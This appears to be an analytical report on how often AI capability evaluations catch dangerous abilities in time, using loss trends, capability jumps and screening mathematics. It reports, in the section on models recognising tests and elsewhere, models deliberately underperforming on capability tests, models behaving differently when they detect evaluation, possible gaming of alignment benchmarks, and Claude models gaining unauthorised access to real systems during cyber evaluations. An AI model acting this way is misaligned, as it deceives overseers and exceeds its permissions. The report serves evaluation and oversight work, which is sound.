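OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published a different kind of measurement, *pretraining loss*. Also called log-perplexity, it measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is measured after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches the model to solve problems. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures, which go back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

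Because the fitted lines are straight, dividing the margin in loss by the yearly fall in loss gives the window's length in years. A hypothetical margin of 0.03 would last 16 months at the old rate and just over two months at the new one.

This evidence doesn't justify shortening every window sevenfold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the drop occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and the delayed improvements then arrived together. If gw is right, the fast rate is partly due to catching up and won't last.

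Loss also doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. Yet METR estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.2. An alert based on loss alone could have missed this sixtyfold rise. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the same effect in open-weight models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models with equal loss, scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall.

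The opposite error is also possible, because the broader indices show no break matching the one in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, suggested on 5 December, that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. For now, a sharp fall in loss is a good reason to measure $d$ again, but a window should not be calculated from it.

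There is better evidence that growth has sped up, though much of it is confidential. METR spent time inside Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, the 89-day doubling time would fall to about 45 days. A fourfold margin would then last about three months, with a range of two to four and a half months. The 17-week slow response from the previous section would take longer than the three-month estimate, even with a test on the first day.

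METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. The blogger nostalgebraist disagrees, arguing in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering), and Anthropic's did so a year later, possibly because of the same change. If nostalgebraist is right, a developer can measure the new doubling time and use it for a while, but if METR is right, $d$ may keep shrinking during the window itself, which would make any window calculated from past data too long.

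### When one model jumps over the warning range

A large enough step from one finished model to the next can skip the warning range, as in the earlier example of a jump from 35% to 65%. Let $M$ be the margin and $J$ the size of the step, both in doublings. If the step is no larger than the margin, at least one model falls in the warning range. If the step is larger, and the last model below the alert threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within one step of it, the chance that a model falls in the range is $M/J$. With a fourfold margin (two doublings) and eightfold steps (three doublings), one crossing in three would skip the range. Testing checkpoints could catch the ability within the range, unless it also appears suddenly during training.

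Researchers have argued for years about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which models did no better than chance until, beyond some scale, their scores rose steeply. They concluded that these abilities could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed the jumps to the scoring, since many of the tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer. When they scored similar outputs with partial credit, the jumps largely became smooth curves.

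AISI's 32-step simulated network, described earlier, shows how this works. For simplicity, the example assumes that every step is equally hard and that the model stops at its first failure, and it uses invented percentages.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average number of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
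| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

The share of complete attacks stays near zero until the chance of success per step passes 90%, then rises sharply, while the number of steps completed starts rising much sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore supports using partial credit for alerts. It is less reassuring about the danger itself, because an attacker who needs all 32 steps gains nothing from completing 15. For that attacker, the chance of success rises abruptly, as the table shows for complete attacks, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

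Newer work supports both sides. METR's trend is smooth, and for models up to March 2025 an exponential curve fitted it much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Average performance over many tasks can rise steadily while models go abruptly from always failing a single task to always succeeding at it, and a dangerous capability may depend on only a few tasks.

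The estimate can also be wrong because equal proportional gains in time horizon are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on how long it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the formula gives 14 months for either tenfold gain, but a window between 3 and 30 minutes would be far shorter.

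Whether progress looks abrupt can also depend on what the test allows. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. A developer relying only on a test like that could have missed the speedup.

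### Two jumps in hacking ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to selected organisations. The model had already been available inside the company for at least six weeks, so internal use began by about 24 February. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws.

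That figure lets us estimate the size of the step. Opus 4.6 had come out about two months before the announcement. If Opus 4.6 was on trend, Mythos Preview represented roughly nine months of ordinary progress in one release. We can therefore set $J$ to nine months and $M$ to the window from the formula, with both measured in months of ordinary progress. A step of this size can't skip a 14-month window, but it has a one-in-nine chance of skipping an 8-month window and a five-in-nine chance of skipping a 4-month window.

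Even a test on the first day of internal use would have given only six weeks' warning before the April launch, a week less than the fast response time in the previous section. Anthropic gained time by limiting who got the model, and didn't release a model of the same class generally until early June, about 15 weeks after internal use began. Outsiders learned more slowly, as METR posted a time horizon for an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May, more than ten weeks after internal use began.

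The jump was specific to exploiting flaws. Epoch AI found the practical gain in finding them unclear. An alert based on skill at finding flaws might therefore have given no warning of a model that was unusually good at exploiting them, even though a safety framework puts both skills under the same heading.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 23 October 2026, made an even clearer jump. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that it scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor. That increase crosses both of the invented thresholds from the opening section, 40% and 60%.

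Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the score from 90.5% to 81%. This serious effort to limit misuse took away only about a sixth of the gain over the predecessor. The rest presumably came from improvements in general abilities, such as writing code and keeping track of long tasks. A developer can therefore cross a danger threshold in hacking without trying to, and a plan that covers only models trained for hacking would miss it.

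If the two releases were four months apart (another invented figure) and ability rose evenly in between, Moonshot would have had about seven weeks between the two thresholds, because the range from 40% to 60% covers 20 of the 48 points gained. People outside the company had no time between the thresholds, because the model they could use from 23 October was already above both. They could download its weights twelve days later, from 4 November.

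### How well forecasts have done

If forecasts were good enough, a developer could set an alert on a predicted score and wouldn't need to catch a model inside the range. Forecasts of loss have a good record. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, still recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

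The hard part is predicting a particular ability from loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Average performance across many tasks is easier to forecast from small training runs than performance on any single task. Such forecasts are therefore much more useful for estimating how good the next model will be in general than for estimating whether it will be able to break into a hospital's network.

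Forecasters can also predict a model's time horizon from its other test scores. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted a time horizon of 16 hours, based on the close relation between overall capability scores and measured horizons in 14 earlier reasoning models ($R^2 = 0.977$). METR published its result a month later and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the test could not show whether the forecast was right or much too low. This method also requires a finished model with test scores, which leaves little time before release.

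Forecasts based only on the trend give more notice but have larger errors. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Steady growth to 24 hours would have reached 12 hours around July. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, if its central estimate is right, so the forecast was about five months late. By early March, Cotra was calling it much too conservative. A five-month error is longer than the whole four-month window that a fourfold margin gives if ability doubles every two months, and more than half of the eight-month window if ability doubles every four.

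## Estimating how often a test misses

The windows in the previous section are only useful if a test gives warning inside them, and tests sometimes miss. A test with a sensitivity of 70%, run once per window, misses three in ten dangerous capabilities even if the developer has estimated the window perfectly. Developers can't easily measure sensitivity, because a test gives the same reassuring result when it misses a capability as when the model is harmless. But they can look at the ways a test fails and judge how much each one matters.

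### Weak elicitation

A model may fail a task it can do because testers gave it poor prompts, too few attempts or too few tools. Davidson and colleagues found that better prompting and tools often improve a model more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, so testers who leave them out are in effect testing a much weaker model.

The doubling-time formula converts such a shortfall into a delay. If the testers measure a time horizon that is too short by a factor of $g$, and the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the warning comes late by

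$$\text{delay} = d \times \log_2 g.$$

At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a test that measures half the true horizon delays the warning by more than four months. A developer with a fourfold margin between the two thresholds loses the whole window if weak elicitation makes its test measure only a quarter of the true horizon. This holds at any speed of progress, because the delay and the window are both two doublings long.

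Error bars usually don't cover this problem, so a narrow interval can still lie well below what a model can do. Bova and colleagues explain that when METR tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, its standard errors measured how much the scores might have changed with a different selection of similar tasks. METR separately expected the scores to be too low, because it had little computing time and little time to improve the software around the model.

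The amount of elicitation needed depends on the danger. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that for misuse, testers need to get at least as much out of a model as a malicious user could. Testers have an advantage if they can fine-tune a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. They lose that advantage if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them. For a model that might cause harm on its own, testers have no human opponent to outdo and must get close to the limit of what the model can do. More time helps in every case, and Anthropic has lengthened its test interval partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

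### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can't separate two models that both score near the maximum. Constantin quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Slater's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and by late 2025 Slater had dismissed those tests as "useless". Slater's firm works in security testing, so it has some interest in saying so.

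A top score sets off any alert based on that test, so it doesn't wrongly clear a model. The miss happens afterwards, when every new model sets off the alert and staff have to judge whether the latest one is really different. Two competent teams may disagree about that.

Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic with the danger that AI could automate AI research. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's best task-based tests for this danger had saturated, and that Anthropic still rated the risk as low but with less confidence. METR then reviewed the question with access to a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found that those models had plausibly already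 crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same danger.

"Plausible" is well short of a finding that the tests missed a crossing. But if experts can't tell whether a model has crossed an alert threshold, the threshold gives staff no clear date to start work on safeguards.

### Tests of the wrong thing

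Evaluators may overlook a threat, or they may test for it with a poor stand-in. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure on a stand-in task is reassuring only if any model that could do the dangerous task could also do the stand-in. For example, a company that tests whether a model can find software flaws learns little about whether it can get into networks by tricking employees out of their passwords. Barnett and Thiergart expect the problem to be worse for models that act on their own, which might use routes that no human attacker would think of.

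Alert thresholds also rely on the assumption that the partial ability appears before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart grant that some sequences are predictable, since a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they doubt that anyone can rigorously justify the assumption in general.

Their argument includes no measurements. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some figures on coverage, though for a search of old test records rather than a capability test. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting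 material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The first scan did not include the transcripts that contained the fourth incident, so reading its 141,000 transcripts more carefully, or scanning them every week, would not have found it.

### Models that recognise a test

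A model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. This can be enough to spoil a test of behaviour, such as whether a model sabotages its user's work. A capability test is harder to spoil, because the model would also have to perform below its ability. Bova and colleagues cite 2024 tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI behaviour, in which evaluators saw models deliberately underperform on dangerous-capability tests. These results show that models can do this, but not how often they do it in an ordinary evaluation.

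Much of the concern in 2026 has been about tests of behaviour. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It argued that the model's recognition of tests may have weakened the assessment. Anthropic concedes part of this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that they may have stronger covert capabilities.

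Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's fullest statement of doubt in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. But they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their review therefore gives a reason to distrust the methods but does not measure how often they fail.

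They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement therefore depends mostly on the capability tests, but a misaligned model might underperform on exactly those tests. To avoid circular reasoning, evaluators need separate evidence that the model performed as well as it could. One crude check is to compare its score on the dangerous task with the score predicted from its other results. A large shortfall would be suspicious, though a model that underperformed on every test would pass.

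Training can cause a similar problem even if the model doesn't intend it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. If it has, scores may be improving partly because the tests have become less sensitive.

### A mathematical model of missed detections

Bova and colleagues offer a way to combine these causes into one quantity. They place danger on a single scale, $y$, and write $y_t$ for the level AI has actually reached at time $t$. Every test belongs to some level on the scale. The function $r(y)$ describes how good the tests are around level $y$. Tests in a thin slice of the scale, of width $du$ at level $u$, detect the ability with probability $r(u)\,du$. Bova and colleagues call this function "test sensitivity", but sensitivity in screening is a probability,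 while $r$ is a rate per unit of danger and can exceed 1. "Detection rate" is a safer name here.

Their estimate of how dangerous AI is, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level at which any test detects the ability:

$$\hat{y} = \sup\{y : M(y) = 1\},$$

where $M(y) = 1$ means that the test at level $y$ gave a positive result. Tests above the true level $y_t$ always come out negative. For the estimate to be no higher than some level $x$, the tests in every slice between $x$ and $y_t$ have to miss. Multiplying the chances of all those misses gives the distribution of the estimate:

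$$P(\hat{y} \le x) = \exp\left(-\int_{x}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The chance that testers have detected the crossing of a threshold $y^*$ is 1 minus the result for $x = y^*$. If the detection rate is a constant $k$, that chance is $1 - e^{-k(y_t - y^*)}$, and the estimate eventually averages about $1/k$ below the true level.

In their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI advances by one unit per time step. They compare a high detection rate with one a quarter as large (rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results). They also let the detection rate drop to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build new tests.

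| Scenario | Detection rate | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Expected lag if detected (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good tests at every level | High | Almost 0 | 0.5 |
| Equally good tests at every level | Low | Just under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Testing thins out above level 6 | High | About 0.1 | Just under 0.5 |
| Testing thins out above level 6 | Low | 0.4 | 1.27 |
| Threshold lies in the thinly tested range | High or low | Over 0.8 | About 1 |

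In the low-rate case with even testing, each of the five units above the threshold contributes 0.5 to the exponent, so the chance of a miss is $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%. When testing thins out, the first unit still contributes 0.5, more than the other four combined, which contribute 0.1 each. The chance of a miss rises to $e^{-0.9}$, or 41%. If the threshold is at 8 instead, only two thinly tested units are above it, and the chance is $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%.

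In the low-rate case, the average lag in the last column falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps as testing gets worse, because many crossings that testers would have detected late now go undetected and drop out of the average. A developer who tracked only the delay of successful warnings would think the tests had improved.

These lags are measured from the threshold, so if the threshold is the dangerous level, every detection in the table is late. A developer who wants warning beforehand can apply the same formula to the range between the alert and danger thresholds. Suppose one unit of the scale is one doubling of ability and the range spans two doublings. Tests with a detection rate of 2 then have a 98% chance of giving warning within the range, those with a rate of 0.5 have a 63% chance, and those with a rate of 0.1 have an 18% chance. These figures do not yet account for the time between tests.

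Bova and colleagues also try the reverse arrangement, with weak tests up to level 6 and strong ones above it. Before AI reaches the threshold, testers badly underestimate how dangerous it has become, and detection comes about one step later than with even testing. They conclude that a fixed budget should be split between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. In another simulation, competition between companies drives down spending on new tests. Early investment keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but they fall far behind just past the threshold. A good record so far can therefore be misleading if nobody has paid for the next set of tests.

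### False alarms and a single scale

Bova and colleagues assume that tests in their model never give false positives, which they describe as unrealistic but which keeps the mathematics tractable. Their estimate depends heavily on this assumption because the estimate uses only the highest positive result. Suppose 50 tests target levels that AI hasn't reached, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm (invented figures). If the errors are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one test gives a false alarm and pushes the estimate too high.

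False alarms do occur. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon using two ways of counting cheating, and the results were more than four doublings apart. Someone who accepted the higher estimate would have declared that the model had crossed thresholds it may not have been near.

False alarms can also cause misses. Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to good testing, where staff dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, especially when a deadline is close. Warnings are easier to dismiss when a test has produced many false alarms. A developer could require a second positive result before acting, but that also lowers sensitivity. If two independent tests each have a sensitivity of 70%, both will detect a dangerous capability only 49% of the time.

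The single scale can also hide a new danger. If a model at level 8 for hacking and level 2 for biology is followed by one at level 8 for both, the highest detected level is still 8, so the estimate doesn't change. Separate scales for separate threats would fix this, and most company frameworks already treat threats separately.

Combinations of abilities are harder to handle. Bova and colleagues think the greatest risks come from systems that combine abilities, such as long-term planning and deception. A system could stay below the alert threshold on each scale and still be dangerous because it combines the two. They leave open how to model several related scales together. For now, developers probably need some tests of tasks that require several abilities, such as attacking a simulated network from start to finish.

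### Why a second test often misses too

A test is more likely to miss a capability that the previous test missed, because the usual causes of a miss persist. The same team tends to use the same prompts and tools, and a threat that nobody thought of in March is usually missing from the June test as well. If misses were independent, two tests that each miss 30% of the time would both miss only 9% of the time. Shared causes make that figure higher, so frequent testing can't be relied on to make up for a mediocre test.

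Bova and colleagues partly allow for this. As long as the tests stay the same, their model keeps the old results, so rerunning tests at levels that AI had already reached adds no information. Only tests at newly reached levels, or newly written tests, do. But they assume that new tests are independent of the old ones, and that failing the more severe tests gives no information about the chance of passing an easier one. Weak elicitation would violate both assumptions, because it lowers scores on all the tests together.

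The table compares three invented cases in which a single test misses 30% of the time. In the middle case, there is a 20% chance that the test has a blind spot and always misses the capability. Otherwise, each run has an independent 12.5% chance of missing it.

| Number of tests in the window | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a possible blind spot | All miss, if fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
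| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 1% | 20% | 30% |

If a test may have a blind spot, running it a second time helps somewhat, and further runs hardly help at all. Halving the chance of a blind spot from 20% to 10% would help as much as the second run, because a single run would then miss 21% of the time. Two runs of the improved test would miss 11% of the time, while the original test would miss at least 20% of the time however often it was repeated.

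Such a blind spot can last for months. The post on Anthropic's August report mentions a gap in one safeguard, a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons, that went unnoticed for eleven months. A quarterly check with the same blind spot would have passed the classifier at least three times.

Unlike a true blind spot, weak elicitation only delays detection, because as models improve, even poor prompting eventually reveals the ability, after the delay calculated earlier. Testing more often only shortens the wait between the date the ability becomes detectable and the next test. To get a warning sooner, the developer has to change the test itself, perhaps by bringing in new tools or people who didn't design the first version.

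### Ways to measure sensitivity

Bova and colleagues found it too hard to infer detection rates from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, so they left a full case study to later work. A developer has better options for estimating these rates because it has access to its own models.

One way to estimate how often a test misses is to plant a known ability, much as airports check their screeners by hiding dummy weapons in luggage. One team trains some copies of a model to have a harmless ability but not normally show it. Evaluators who don't know which copies have the ability then run their usual procedure, and the share they find is an estimate of the procedure's sensitivity. They can also test copies without the ability to measure false alarms.

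Small trials can establish only a loose lower bound on sensitivity. If evaluators find the ability in all $n$ copies, the 95% lower confidence bound is $0.05^{1/n}$. Ten successes out of ten therefore show only that sensitivity is at least 74%. It takes 29 out of 29 to show 90%, and 59 out of 59 to show 95%. These bounds assume that the trials are independent, but ten copies made in the same way are closer to one trial than to ten. A planted ability may also be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

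A second team can also test the same model without seeing the first team's results. Suppose the first team finds 12 harmful tasks that the model can do and the second finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10, so its sensitivity is about 80%. A method much like the one ecologists use to count fish in a lake gives an estimated total of $12 \times 10 / 8 = 15$ tasks, of which the teams have found 14 between them.

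This method also depends on the two teams missing tasks independently. If they use similar prompts, they might both miss the same six tasks instead of just one. The true total would then be 20 and the first team's sensitivity 60%. Shared misses make the sensitivity estimate too high, so the second team should differ from the first as much as possible.

Anthropic's two scans are a small real example. The first found three of the four incidents now known, a sensitivity of 75%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. The scans also weren't fully independent. The first used an AI agent, and the second had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial filter had flagged. If Claude tends to overlook some kind of break-in, both scans may have missed it.

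An outside review is a weaker check than a retest unless the reviewers have their own evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed the March version of the Opus 4.6 report, it could use its own time-horizon measurements and early results from unreleased evaluations, as well as what Anthropic shared. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's internal report. Reviewers with only a company's report can find weak reasoning, but they can't discover an ability that the company's tests missed. Cotra recommends publishing more of the evidence, which would let others look for gaps too, but acknowledges that METR left its prompts out of its own published investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

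Retesting old models with today's methods is probably the easiest way to estimate how often a test misses. Suppose a model scored 35% on the invented hacking test in January, below the alert threshold of 40%, and the same weights score 45% in September with better tools, which means the January test missed. Repeating this for several past models shows how far elicitation usually falls short, and a developer who does the same with time horizons gets a value of $g$ for the delay formula. The estimate is still a minimum, because next year's tools may bring out more.

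None of these measurements covers threats that nobody has thought of, so the developer has to judge that risk separately. If evaluators find all ten planted abilities, and staff put the chance that the test has some blind spot at an assumed one in five, a cautious estimate of sensitivity is $0.8 \times 74\%$, or about 59%. Running the test more often can raise the 74% but not the 0.8.

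## Calculating the chance that a schedule catches a capability in time

A developer can use estimates of the window, the response time and the test's sensitivity to calculate the chance that a given schedule catches a dangerous capability in time. "In time" means that safeguards are working before the window closes, without anyone delaying the deployment. Screening statisticians had worked out most of the mathematics by 1984.

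The calculation uses an invented example in which windows last six months on average, a response takes two months, and the developer can test every six months, every three months or every month. The average window is about what a fourfold margin gives at METR's doubling time since 2024, and the response time is towards the fast end of the 7 to 17 weeks estimated earlier.

### Windows of a known length

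Let $S$, for sojourn time, be the length of a window (the $W$ of the earlier formulas), and let $T$ be the test interval. If a window is equally likely to open at any moment between two tests, the wait until the next test is equally likely to be anything from zero to $T$. A perfect test catches the capability if that wait is no longer than the window, so

$$P(\text{caught}) = \frac{S}{T}, \quad \text{or 1 if } S \ge T.$$

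If every window lasted exactly six months, a yearly test would catch half the capabilities and a test every six months would catch them all.

With a response time of $R$, a test is useful only in the first $S - R$ months of the window, as shown earlier, so the chance becomes

$$P(\text{caught in time}) = \frac{S - R}{T}, \quad \text{kept between 0 and 1.}$$

If responding takes two months, only four months of the six-month window leave enough time to act. Testing every six months then catches 67% of capabilities in time, and testing every three months or every month catches all of them.

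### Windows of varying length

Windows vary in length, and the developer doesn't know in advance how long the next one will be. The usual assumption in screening is that the lengths follow an exponential distribution, so an open window's chance of closing in the next week doesn't depend on how long it has already been open. If the mean is $m$, the chance that a window lasts longer than some time $u$ is $e^{-u/m}$. With a mean of six months, 28% of windows close within two months and 14% last more than a year.

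To find the chance of a catch, take the probability that the window is still open after a wait of $u$, and average it over all waits from zero to $T$:

$$P(\text{caught}) = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^{-u/m}\,du = \frac{m}{T}(1 - q), \qquad q = e^{-T/m}.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that a window open at one test is still open at the next. In the example, testing every six months catches 63% of capabilities, every three months 79%, and every month 92%.

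This formula is based on a model from Marvin Zelen and Manning Feinleib, who in 1969 described disease as passing from a "pre-clinical" to a "clinical" state. The opening page of their paper, which is reproduced in *Fitting a Model of the Mortality Reductions* (Hanley, Liu and Saarela, 2016), limits the analysis to people who are examined only once. *The theory of periodic screening I* (Prorok, 1976) extended the theory to repeated examinations and derived the proportion of cases they detect. In *Simplified models of screening for chronic disease*, Day and Walter (1984) then showed how to estimate sojourn times and sensitivity from a screening programme's records. They found that the exponential distribution fitted data from an American breast-cancer trial better than the alternatives they tried. Nobody has comparable data for AI, so the formula uses the exponential distribution mainly because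 it is simple.

It also makes the response time easy to include. Draisma and Rosmalen (2013), in *A note on the catch-up time method*, explain that when sojourn times are exponential, the time remaining after detection has the same distribution as the whole sojourn time. The chance that at least $R$ remains is therefore $e^{-R/m}$, whenever the test took place, and

$$P(\text{caught in time}) = \frac{m}{T}(1 - q)\,e^{-R/m}.$$

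With a two-month response, the three schedules in the example catch 45%, 56% and 66% in time.

### The ceiling set by the response time

As tests become more frequent, the first part of the formula approaches 1, but $e^{-R/m}$ doesn't change. In the example it is 72%, so no testing frequency can raise the chance above that. The other 28% of windows are shorter than two months and close before safeguards could be ready, even if a test catches the capability on the first day.

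If the mean window is two months instead of six, a perfect test with an instant response would still catch 32%, 52% or 79% of capabilities, depending on the schedule. With the two-month response, those figures fall to 12%, 19% and 29%, and no schedule could catch more than 37% in time. A developer that counts only detections might consider monthly testing adequate, even though most capabilities would be detected too late or not at all.

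A developer can also use the ceiling to work out how quickly it must respond. To keep the ceiling at 90%, it must respond within 19 days if windows average six months, or within about six days if they average two months. It would reach that 90% only by testing continuously with a perfect test.

### Adding tests that miss

Let $b$ be the sensitivity of one run of the test, and suppose first that misses are independent. The first test after the window opens catches a fraction $b$ of what a perfect test would have caught. For the second test to get its chance, the first must have missed (probability $1-b$) and the window must still be open (probability $q$). The third needs both to happen twice, and so on, which gives the series

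$$b\left[1 + (1-b)q + (1-b)^2q^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{b}{1-(1-b)q}.$$

The full formula is then

$$P(\text{caught in time}) = \frac{m}{T}(1-q) \times \frac{b}{1-(1-b)q} \times e^{-R/m}.$$

Apart from the response time, this is the formula that *Recovery of the breast screening programme following pandemic-related delays* uses for British mammography, simplified for a disease that few women get in any one year. That paper follows Day and Walter.

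Maintenance engineers use the same reasoning for machines, where a defect can be visible for some time before it causes a breakdown. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* reports that case studies almost never supported the assumption that inspections find every defect. In Wang's example, a defect takes about 33 days on average to cause a breakdown, and each inspection finds 70% of the defects present. With weekly inspections, the formula gives an 83% chance of finding a defect before it causes a breakdown.

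If instead every test misses the same 30% of capabilities, the chance is 0.7 times what it would be with a perfect test. The table gives the results for both kinds of miss, with a two-month response in every column except the third.

| Mean window (months) | Test interval (months) | Perfect test, instant response | Perfect test | 70% sensitivity, independent misses | 70% sensitivity, same 30% always missed |
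|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 63% | 45% | 36% | 32% |
| 6 | 3 | 79% | 56% | 48% | 39% |
| 6 | 1 | 92% | 66% | 62% | 46% |
| 6 | Continuous | 100% | 72% | 72% | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 32% | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 3 | 52% | 19% | 14% | 13% |
| 2 | 1 | 79% | 29% | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | Continuous | 100% | 37% | 37% | 26% |

Whether misses are independent or always the same hardly matters when tests are rare, because few windows stay open long enough for a second test. The difference is largest when tests are frequent. With six-month windows and independent misses, running the weaker test about every seven weeks catches as much as running a perfect test every three months. If the misses are always the same, even running the weaker test continuously catches less than the perfect test does. *The Impact of Model Assumptions on Personalized Lung Cancer Screening Recommendations* compared lung-cancer models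 and found a similar trade-off, with models that assumed a more sensitive test more likely to favour longer intervals.

Real tests probably fall somewhere between the last two columns. In *Nonbleeding adenomas*, van der Meulen, Lansdorp-Vogelaar and colleagues (2016) studied a bowel-cancer test that looks for blood in stool. A simulation that assumed no systematic misses predicted more detections in the second round of a Dutch trial than doctors made. To match the trial, they had to assume that the test missed 26% of advanced adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in every round, probably because those growths don't bleed. That assumption lowered the estimated reduction in bowel-cancer deaths from 59% to 55%.

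### A check against a real programme

We can compare the formula's prediction with results from a French bowel-cancer programme that offered 45,603 people a stool test every two years. Jouve, Remontet and colleagues (2001), in *Estimation of screening test (Hemoccult®) sensitivity in colorectal cancer mass screening*, estimated a sensitivity of 57% and a mean sojourn time of 2.56 years. The programme counted detections, not cures, so we assume an instant response. The formula then predicts that screening would find 49% of cancers. The programme found 43%, detecting 169 cancers while another 220 appeared within two years of a clean test.

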